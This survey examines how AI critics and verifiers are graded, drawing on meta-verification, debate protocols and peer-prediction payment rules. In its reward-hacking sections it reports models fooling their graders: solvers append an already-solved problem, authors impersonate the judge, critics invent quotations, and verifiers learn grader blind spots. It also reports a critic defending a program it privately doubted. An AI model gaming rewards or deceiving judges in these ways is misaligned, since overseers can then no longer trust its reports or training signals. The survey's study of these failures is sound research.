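| Score 0, one invented fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score 0, one fatal fault and one invented fault | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
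| Score 0, one of two fatal faults found | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0.5, a minor fault found but the fatal one missed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 1, no faults found | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The meta-verifier checks only the faults that a report lists. It is instructed to accept a report that lists no faults, even if the proof is obviously wrong. R_score penalises the verifier for missing a proof's only fatal fault, but nothing penalises it for stopping after it finds the first of two fatal faults.

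The meta-verifier checks both whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score, and both checks matter. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes two explanations that preferred the same, better answer. One identified a conversion error in the worse answer, while the other called that answer's result, "about 5 minutes", correct. Both got almost full marks for supporting their verdict, so a grader that checked only whether the reasons led to the verdict would have missed the second explanation's false claim.

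With the new reward, the average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate. The accuracy result can be trusted because experts had scored the proofs. But the meta-verifier graded the reports, and the verifier had just been trained to get high grades from it. The average would almost certainly have risen whether the reports improved or the verifier learned which flaws the meta-verifier misses.

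The starting figure of 0.85 may also understate the original problem, because reports that found no faults usually get 1 by default. If half the reports found none, for example, those that alleged faults would have averaged only 0.70.

Meta-verification has since spread beyond proofs. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies it to images. The critic must explain what is wrong with each image it rejects, and a separate model scores whether the explanation identifies a real problem.

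### Labels without people

As the company's proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to find and experts took longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a rule that assumes, as OSVerify's designers do, that a model can check an alleged fault more reliably than it can find one:

1. The verifier writes n independent reports on a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each report that alleges faults m times. The report is valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
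3. If at least k of the reports with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. Otherwise, the proof goes to an expert or is thrown away.

Here is an example with invented values, n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2.

| Report | Score | Checks that confirm it | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | none needed | – |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 of 5 | yes |
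| 5 | 0.5 | 2 of 5 | no |
| 6 | 0 | 4 of 5 | yes |
| 7 | 0 | 3 of 5 | yes |
| 8 | 0 | 1 of 5 | no |

The lowest score is 0, and two of the three reports that gave it are valid, so the label is 0. A simple vote would not have produced a 0, since five of the eight reports did not call the proof fatally flawed. If one more check had gone against report 7, only one valid report would have given a 0, and the rule would have left the proof unlabelled.

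Letting a minority of reports overrule the majority makes sense when faults are hard to find. If each report has a 30% chance of finding the fatal fault, and the reports err independently, the chance that all eight miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. But eight runs of one model do not really err independently. A kind of fault that the verifier never detects will get a label of 1 however large n is, and the next verifier will learn from that label.

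In the last two rounds of training, this rule replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that "quality checks" found the labels in good agreement with expert judgments, but they give no figure. Experts also marked the finished system's proofs that the verifier had rated highest, and found that the system had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. This is good evidence that the verifier can recognise a correct proof, but much weaker evidence about its dismissals, because nobody reports how many of the rejected proofs were sound or how many of the alleged faults were real.

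### Grading against experts' notes

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the grader an answer key. Experts with doctoral-level training read 888 proofs that models had written for university problems. They marked the first fatal error, any earlier errors that were easy to repair, and the reason for each. The grader, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compares a critic's report with these notes and is told not to judge the proof itself.

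One of the proofs tries to show that, of all curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. Step 9 assumes without proof that a shortest curve exists, which is a fatal error, and step 5 has a minor sign error. A critic that finds both errors gets 1, and one that finds only the fatal error gets 0.75. A critic that rejects the proof because of the sign error alone gets 0.5, and one that accepts the proof gets 0. The scale therefore separates a correct verdict from a warranted dismissal, though it is more lenient than DeepSeek's because a critic that rejects a bad proof for an invented reason still gets 0.5.

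Human graders agreed with gpt-oss-120b 96.7% of the time, so comparing a report with expert notes seems fairly easy. The critics' task was much harder. At its highest setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its score on them fell to 55 when its reasons were also graded, an average of about 0.75 per correct rejection. Across 11 models, grading only the verdicts raised the overall score, balanced F1, by 9 points. Balanced F1 combines the results on valid and invalid proofs, so a critic cannot do well by accepting or rejecting everything.

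GPT-5.5 also wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, for instance by treating a conventional omission or harmless notation as a serious error.

Kong and colleagues then used the same grades as a reward to train a 35-billion-parameter model from Shanghai AI Laboratory. They tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of training.

| Training, with each row from the fourth adding to the one above | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1 |
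|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for graded reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| Plus more annotated proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Plus repaired proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Plus eight checks that must all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

The final version beat GPT-5.5, which scored 70.6. The table counts only verdicts, so a critic could not have improved its result just by writing reasons that the grader rated highly. Grading the reasons added only 4.8 points over the verdict-only reward, or about two proofs if about half of the 94 were invalid. A much larger gain came from adding about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data. Kong and colleagues added them because experts had mostly annotated flawed proofs and the critic was rejecting too many proofs.

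### Learning to please the grader

The main worry about graded criticism is that critics learn what the grader favors. Human raters may favor long reviews, for example, and a model grader may have blind spots that a critic can find by trial and error.

In experiments with question-answering models, the results of training depended heavily on the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76–82% of judgments about medical and science answers. When it supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. When gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, supplied the reward, both scores rose together. The panel still rejected 15–28% of the points that gpt-oss-120b newly credited, but that share did not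 grow.

One reply to the worry is therefore a better grader, which can come from using expert notes or from combining many judgments. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to mark every step of a mathematical solution without human labels or correct answers. A model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority decided whether each step was correct. The critic trained on these labels scored 67.5 on a test of finding the first wrong step, compared with 63.9 for a critic trained on single checks and 66.4 for one trained on labels from a model that knew the correct final answer. They explain that knowing the answer misled the labelling model into approving bad steps that led to a correct answer and rejecting good steps that led to a wrong one. When they marked 788 steps themselves, they agreed with the majority labels 89% of the time and with single checks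 76% of the time.

When Rahman and colleagues used their critic to reward a model for solving problems, the solver learned to exploit the reward. At the end of its answer, it added an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The critic judged that problem instead and gave full marks, while the solver's real accuracy fell almost to zero. When the reward was the share of correct steps, the solver split simple operations into many trivial steps. Under another formula, it put the whole solution into a single step.

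Strict rules about layout stopped the first trick. Solvers trained with the best version of the critic then averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for solvers rewarded using the correct answers. The critic's explanations seem to have helped, because on three of the tests a version that explained its marks produced much better solvers than a version that gave only marks. However, the researchers could catch the cheating because they knew the answers to the test problems. A critic that fooled its grader about an essay's weaknesses would be harder to catch.

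Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement directly, by treating the most common of 16 answers as correct, but this went worse. It worked at first, but after 150 training steps the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### When AI reviews train AI reviewers

Automatic labelling also means that critics learn from other models' criticism, which can make their judgments more alike. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on peer review in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*. They first trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, then had it review papers from 2024. From this model they trained four successors on 2024 reviews, of which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% were AI-written. The successors were otherwise trained the same way, and all four reviewed the same 2,000 unseen papers.

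Ratings bunched together when the last round of training used only AI-written reviews. The share of papers rated 3 fell from 20.1% to 11.2%, and the share rated 6 rose from 33.4% to 40.0%. Entropy, which measures how evenly a reviewer uses the scale, fell from 2.31 to 2.18, equivalent to using 4.5 ratings equally often instead of 5.0. Entropy was even lower, at 2.14, when 33% of the reviews were AI-written, so a modest share was enough to narrow the ratings.

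The models inflated the scores of weak papers most. When an official reviewer had given a 3, the model trained only on official reviews gave a 5 or 6 in 55% of cases, and the model trained only on AI reviews did so in 69%. Such a critic dismisses too little, and second-order raters who see only its dismissals would not notice.

The text of the reviews also became more uniform. Ho and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distances between reviews. After training on AI reviews alone, three reviews of the same paper were about 11% closer together, and reviews of different papers varied about 5% less. These distances may partly reflect style, and Ho and colleagues did not test whether valid objections had disappeared. Losing them would be serious, because Liu and colleagues found that most issues in peer review are mentioned by only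 one reviewer.

A second round of training made reviews more alike only if it included AI reviews again. Models trained on AI reviews in both rounds wrote reviews of the same paper that were 3–8% more alike than those from models trained on AI reviews only in the second. The difference almost vanished when the second round used only official reviews, so keeping human reviews in the training data seems to help. Ho and colleagues also filtered out malformed and repetitive reviews, but nobody graded the objections, so their experiment does not show what happens when a critic learns only from criticism that has passed a check. Grading could remove generic complaints, but it could also remove unusual objections and narrow the range further.

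They also tried to repair the most affected model without retraining it. For 500 papers, they measured how the model's internal activity differed between processing an official review and processing its own review. They then added a quarter of the average difference to the model's activity while it wrote new reviews, a technique known as steering.

| | Official reviews only | AI reviews only | AI reviews only, with steering |
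|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that match official ones | 74.6% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| Rating entropy | 2.31 | 2.18 | 2.20 |
| Variety across papers | 0.610 | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Variety among reviews of one paper | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.132 |

Steering recovered less than half of the lost agreement with official ratings and about a fifth or less of the lost variety in ratings and across papers. It also made reviews of the same paper even more alike, which defeats much of the purpose of asking for several.

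## The case for letting critic and author argue before a judge

In most methods described so far, the rater hears only from the critic. In a debate, the critic alleges a fault, the claim's author defends the disputed point, and the judge rules on whatever they still disagree about.

### One path through the argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too complicated for people to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

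In a debate, the judge doesn't have to read the whole argument. Suppose a claim rests on five supporting claims, each of which rests on five more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level contains 5⁶ = 15,625 statements. The critic picks one of the first five claims, the author gives its five supports, and the critic picks one of those. After six choices, the judge has a single statement to check.

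If the original claim is false and the reasoning between levels is sound, at least one of its supporting claims must be false, and the same is true at each level below. A critic who knows where the faults are can follow them down to a false statement at the bottom. If everything in the tree is true, every path ends in a true statement. One path can therefore settle the whole dispute, provided that the critic chooses well and the judge can check the last statement. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate to two-player games. A single game of chess between perfect players shows who was winning, even though they leave almost every possible game unplayed.

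In the scheme that Saunders and colleagues described, an answer is good if no criticism can defeat it. Debate adds replies:

there is an answer a such that, for every objection c₁, there is a reply r₁ such that, for every objection c₂, there is a reply r₂ (and so on) that makes the judge side with the author

In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who checks answers directly can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

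Irving and colleagues treated this as an analogy, since real debaters are imperfect and people are not algorithms, and ran a small test. Two agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Claims about film reviews

In 2020, the research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported each of those with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, whereas a judge in a debate usually sees the whole exchange. The method accepted a claim only if the judges found every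 step of its argument likely.

People who saw only the claims guessed no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so its overall accuracy was 69%. However, Ought chose the cut-offs for "likely" after seeing the results, and accuracy fell below 60% with other reasonable cut-offs.

These figures look worse if the question is whether a dismissal was right, because 14 of the 38 claims the method rejected were true. Requiring every step to pass suits Ought's main aim of not accepting false claims, but it also means that one doubtful judgment can get a true claim rejected.

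Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted under another cut-off and found that in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims showed that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason. The second expert could answer only with quotations, which cannot show that something is absent. Ought suggested letting the critic make claims as well.

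### When no single step looks wrong

Debate is efficient because the judge checks only the step the critic disputes, but an author defending a false claim can exploit this. Suppose the author splits the argument into 100 difficult steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The critic may know that the conclusion is wrong but still has to pick a step to attack, and has a 99% chance of picking a true one. The author can then defend that step honestly, and the judge, seeing that it is sound, upholds the claim.

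Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge can't solve it by rejecting every long argument in which the critic fails to find a flaw, because a correct argument with 100 difficult steps looks the same to the judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a debate in which the critic doesn't need to know which step is false. The author, called the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller claims, but the critic, called the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. The prover must then pick one, say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and debate it further. If neither side knows which step is false, the prover has no reliable way to show that the estimates are wrong.

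*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the result that honest debaters can win with about as much computing power as dishonest ones, as long as the arguments are stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its steps don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Many long arguments are unstable. If 100 independent steps must all hold, the conclusion is 37% likely when each step is 99% likely, and 90% likely when each step is 99.9% likely.

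Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat any incorrect argument, but an honest prover may be unable to defend a correct one. The designers therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. This is a real drawback when judging dismissals, because some true claims would lose. The guarantee also describes what good players can achieve, without ensuring that training produces such players. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes an earlier protocol that likewise gives the side arguing for the correct answer an advantage, even when that side's computing time is limited. The recent experiments use simpler forms of debate.

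### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Debate gave mixed results in experiments in 2023 and 2024, mostly helping when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges who could see both the problem and the answer.

A strong model, the author, wrote an answer, and another copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed. Each then made two speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike the debaters in Irving and colleagues' game, both could win, because the critic's task was to be right about the answer rather than to defeat the author. The comparison was consultancy, in which the author defends the answer unopposed. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids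 and applies it to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. They calculated one F1 score for how well a judge identified correct answers and another for incorrect answers, then took the average:

macro-F1 = (F1 for correct answers + F1 for incorrect answers) / 2

Like Kong and colleagues' balanced F1, macro-F1 penalises a judge who accepts every answer. If 75 of 100 answers are correct, such a judge is right 75% of the time, but its F1 is 0.86 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.43.

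The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy, in percentage points. The other columns show the percentage of answers that the critic and the judge got wrong.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 | Critic's errors | Judge's errors, answer only | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 10.7 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 12.1 |
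| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 9.1 | 24.2 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 21.9 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 19.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 20.3 | 16.7 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.4 |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The last two changes are small enough to be chance.

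Criticism helped only where the critic was much better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It wasn't enough for the critic to be better at verifying answers than at producing them, since this was true of all five debater models, including the two whose criticism didn't help.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but another test points the same way. When Elasky and colleagues used the critic's model as the judge in the first pairing, the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3. Scores after debate hardly changed, but the new judge did much better than the original one without a critic.

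Part of the original gain also came from instructions that told the judge to treat the author's defence as biased and to check the answer independently. Under these instructions, the judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs. With simpler instructions, the smaller judge did better after consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7 points.

The table also shows a limit that matters for second-order labels. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, so simply accepting the critic's verdicts would have produced labels of similar quality. The judge gained the critic's knowledge through debate but showed little sign of filtering out the critic's mistakes.

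### Did the judges check?

Elasky and colleagues also measured how often judges did their own work, such as tracing the program or deriving the puzzle's rule, instead of repeating a debater. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for which judges did their own work.

| Debater / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's first assessment | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
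| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The judges that benefited from debate nearly always checked. The other two checked much less once a critic had spoken. A Claude Opus model labelled whether the judges checked, and nobody compared its labels with human ones, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to come from labelling errors.

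Elasky and colleagues illustrate the difference with two cases. In both, the transcripts they published tell a different story from their own account.

The first problem gives two numbers, n and s. The program must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if no such tree exists. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program printed "No" only when s was below n. When the judge saw only the answer, it went through the problem's examples and accepted the program. After the debate, it tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the program printed "Yes" and a tree with a total of 5, and rejected it.

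Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with the objection that the judge checked. In the transcript, however, the critic's official position was that the program was correct. Some of its private reasoning leaked into its speech, including the correct minimum of 2n − 1. The critic noticed that the program might be wrong, recalled an instruction not to change its position, and defended the program anyway. The judge ruled that both author and critic were wrong. This is a good example of a judge checking an objection, but it also shows how a rule against changing sides can suppress a valid one.

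The second problem asks how many grid points one must block to separate the points within distance n of the origin from those outside. The program rounded n up to a power of two and multiplied by four. That gives the right answer for the problem's three examples, but 16 instead of 20 for n = 4. The critic dismissed the program, saying it printed 0 for n = 0, where the correct answer is 1. The judge rejected this objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

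The program in the transcript has a special case for n = 0 and prints 1, although Elasky and colleagues say that the critic had found a real fault there and that the judge invented the special case to explain it away. The judge was right to reject this objection but should not have accepted the program, because its formula is faulty. The critic had even endorsed that formula, thinking the program used a different one. Its verdict was correct, but its reason was false, so its dismissal was unwarranted.

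The judge failed to check something else. It listed 64 as the expected answer for n = 10, but the correct answer is 56. It had apparently taken 64 from the formula it was supposed to be testing.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on debate with a total of 507 human participants. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

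The debate judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among judges who instead heard a single consultant argue for an assigned statement and answer questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started about 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But the debate judges faced a harder test than Elasky and colleagues' judges did, because one debater always had to argue for a falsehood. Dismissals in such a debate are often unwarranted, so a judge can't do well by trusting whoever objects.

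AI judges gained less consistently. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions on their own, so the debaters had little to add.

### What a reply adds

If debate protects authors against unwarranted dismissals, their replies should change some verdicts. Elasky and colleagues tested this by showing judges only the answer and the critic's first assessment. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without the speeches in 94–99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly.

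One reason is that few authors needed protection, since the critics in these pairings wrongly objected to only 1–4% of all answers. Even in those cases, replies led to almost no net reduction in wrong rejections. In the first pairing, the judge wrongly rejected 3.4% of answers both with and without the speeches.

The speeches did change the answers of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, but authors persuaded it about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Its wrongful rejections fell from 11.4% of answers to 7.5%, while its wrongful acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%.

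For tasks like these, an automatic right of reply seems to add reading for little benefit. It may help more when the answer to an objection is somewhere the judge is unlikely to look, such as deep in a long paper. Elasky and colleagues did not test such cases.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' own summary of their work, also warns that replies might become more useful if debaters were trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge.

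Without a critic, the author learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and it received a higher reward in that role when more of the judge's votes went against the author. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

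With the normal judge, letting the author reply to the critic made no difference. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, the reply helped, raising accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge had reached without a reply.

This is probably because these critics had learned to bluff. They made up quotations and falsely said that the author had misread the problem, and the weakened judge often believed them. When the author could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, although the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. Elasky and colleagues' critics had no incentive to bluff, since they lost if they objected to an answer that the judge found correct. A right of reply may therefore matter most when critics gain from every successful dismissal and the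 judge cannot easily check their objections alone.

Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions. Early in training these critics often did, but by the end they rarely conceded anything. Without a limit on length, critics won almost every debate by writing long critiques. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle fault.

Because the judge ruled only on the author's final answer, the reward also let a critic win by opposing a wrong answer with an invented quotation. DeepSeek tried to close the same loophole with meta-verification.

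## The case for paying raters by how well they predict each other

Graded criticism and debate both depend on raters who try to be accurate. But a rater who earns a fixed fee per label earns the most by skimming, and without gold labels the employer can't tell careful work from careless work. Peer prediction is meant to solve this by paying raters according to how well their reports predict other raters' reports, under rules designed to make careful, honest work pay best.

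Getting raters to make an effort and report honestly was a problem before AI critics existed. At the news site Slashdot, moderators rated readers' comments, and "meta-moderators" gave second-order labels by rating the moderators' ratings. Staff noticed that some moderators entered ratings faster than anyone could have read the comments. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, objected that adding meta-moderators "merely pushes the problem of motivating effort and honest reporting up one level". Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, raise the same objection to having people judge peer reviews.

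The simplest rule would pay two raters whenever they agree, but it would encourage them to give the usual answer. Suppose 90% of a critic's dismissals are warranted, and each rater is independently right 80% of the time. A rater who thinks a dismissal is unwarranted should still expect a 62% chance that the other rater will call it warranted. That rater would expect to earn more by saying "warranted", and the employer wouldn't learn of the bad dismissal.

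### Answers that are more common than people expect

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. In its basic form, the score is:

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the respondent's answer, x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave that answer, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of all respondents' predictions of that share. The first part is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. In the second part, yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for each possible answer j. This part is 0 when the predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

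The first part rewards honesty because people's opinions affect what they expect others to think. Suppose 70% of dismissals are warranted, and each rater is independently right 80% of the time and knows these rates. A rater who thinks a dismissal is unwarranted will expect 58% of the others to call it unwarranted, while one who thinks it is warranted will expect 26% to do so.

If the dismissal is unwarranted, about 80% of a large crowd will say so, although the average prediction was only 49%. Those raters earn ln(0.80 / 0.49), or about 0.49, from the first part, while the rest lose 0.86. Raters don't know the truth, but one who thinks the dismissal is unwarranted can expect to earn 0.15 by saying so and to lose 0.47 by saying the opposite.

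A related method uses the same comparison to combine answers. Lu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a famous big city. Those who know it isn't expect most others to say yes, so "no" is more common than people predict, and the method selects it. Similarly, a few raters who had spotted a famous critic's mistake could outweigh a majority who trusted the critic's reputation.

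Some evidence suggests that the truth serum works on people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes experiments in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. The scoring rule heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

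Bayesian truth serum is hard to use for second-order labels. It assumes that raters start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Its guarantee also requires a very large number of raters for each question, but a dismissal usually gets only two or three. Raters must also predict percentages, which people do badly.

### Predicting one other rater

Miller and colleagues' method asks raters only for their own opinions and makes the predictions for them. The organiser takes one rater's report, calculates how likely it makes each possible report from a second rater, and then looks at what the second rater actually said. With a logarithmic rule, the first rater's payment is:

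payment = ln P(second rater's report | first rater's report)

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good one, so paying buyers when their reports agree would encourage this buyer to lie.

Under the logarithmic rule, if a buyer honestly reports "bad", the organiser predicts a 54% chance that another buyer will report "good". This matches the first buyer's own belief, and the expected payment is −0.69. If the first buyer lies and reports "good", the organiser's prediction rises to 71%, which is too high, and the expected payment falls to −0.75. The organiser can add a constant to make payments positive and scale them up to compensate buyers for careful work, without changing which report pays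 best.

Miller and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But there can be other equilibria. If every buyer always says "good", the reports are useless, but each payment is ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is higher than the average of −0.63 for honest buyers.

The organiser must also know the probabilities in advance. For dismissals, these include how often the critic is right and how often raters make each kind of mistake. An organiser who knew all this would already have much of the information that second-order labels are meant to provide.

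### Comparing many dismissals

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the reward for always giving the same answer. Their rule applies when raters choose between two labels and each rater labels several items. A rater earns 1 point for agreeing with another rater on an item they both labelled, minus the agreement one would expect from their labels on other items:

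score = agreement on the same item − expected agreement on different items

Suppose again that 70% of dismissals are warranted and that raters who check are independently right 80% of the time. Two of them agree on a dismissal when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Each says "warranted" 62% of the time, so their labels on two different dismissals match in 0.62² + 0.38² = 52.9% of cases. Their average score is the difference, 0.151.

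| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same dismissal | Agreement on different dismissals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both check | 68.0% | 52.9% | 0.151 |
| One checks, the other always says "warranted" | 62.0% | 62.0% | 0 |
| Both always say "warranted" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both guess, saying "warranted" 62% of the time | 52.9% | 52.9% | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that checking every item and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. The organiser doesn't need to know how many dismissals are warranted or how skilled each rater is. But the proof assumes that raters do better than chance when they try, that the items look alike before anyone checks them, and that raters who don't try guess at random.

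The score is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, p_o − p_e, and omitting the denominator can change whether raters gain by skipping work. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, kappa rose when both raters accepted the same half of the dismissals unread, but their score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would have fallen from 0.23 to 0.20. The rule would therefore reduce their pay, but only by about one-seventh. A rater who skipped half the work while the other did all of it would lose half their pay.

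The rule also pays little for checking a good critic. If a share w of dismissals is warranted and both raters are right with probability a, the honest score is:

2(2a − 1)² × w(1 − w)

When raters are right 80% of the time, the score falls from 0.151 if 70% of dismissals are warranted to 0.034 if 95% are. An employer could multiply all payments by four or five to compensate, but that would also increase the effect of luck on each rater's pay.

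### More than two labels

Second-order raters sometimes need more than two labels, as OSVerify's validator did to separate minor faults from substantial ones. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the multi-task rule to cases like this. They start with a table of differences:

Δ(i, j) = P(A says i and B says j about the same item) − P(A says i) × P(B says j)

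A positive number means that two labels occur together more often than chance would predict. Here is an invented example.

| | B: not real | B: minor | B: substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: not real | +0.13 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| A: minor | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| A: substantial | −0.09 | +0.01 | +0.08 |

If the rule pays only for identical labels, honest raters average 0.13 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.24. But if both call every real fault "substantial", they also earn the two values of 0.01 and average 0.26, which is more than they would earn by labelling honestly.

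Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement rule pays for every pair of labels whose value is positive, even if the labels differ. Honest raters also earn 0.26 under this rule. No other strategy can earn more, because honest raters collect all the positive values and none of the negative ones. Raters who ignore the item always average 0, because each row and column adds up to 0.

However, raters who lump "minor" and "substantial" together still earn 0.26 in this example. Lumping them together no longer earns more, but it saves raters the work of deciding how serious each fault is. This is a weakness for second-order labels, because the rule can pay raters to find out whether a fault exists but not whether it matters.

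Such patterns are common in real ratings. Shnayder and colleagues studied 325,523 assessments that students on online courses gave each other's work, covering 104 questions. Neighbouring grades were often positively correlated. The simpler rule requires that only identical grades be positively correlated, which was true for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. On about half of all the questions, even Correlated Agreement could not distinguish between some of the grades.

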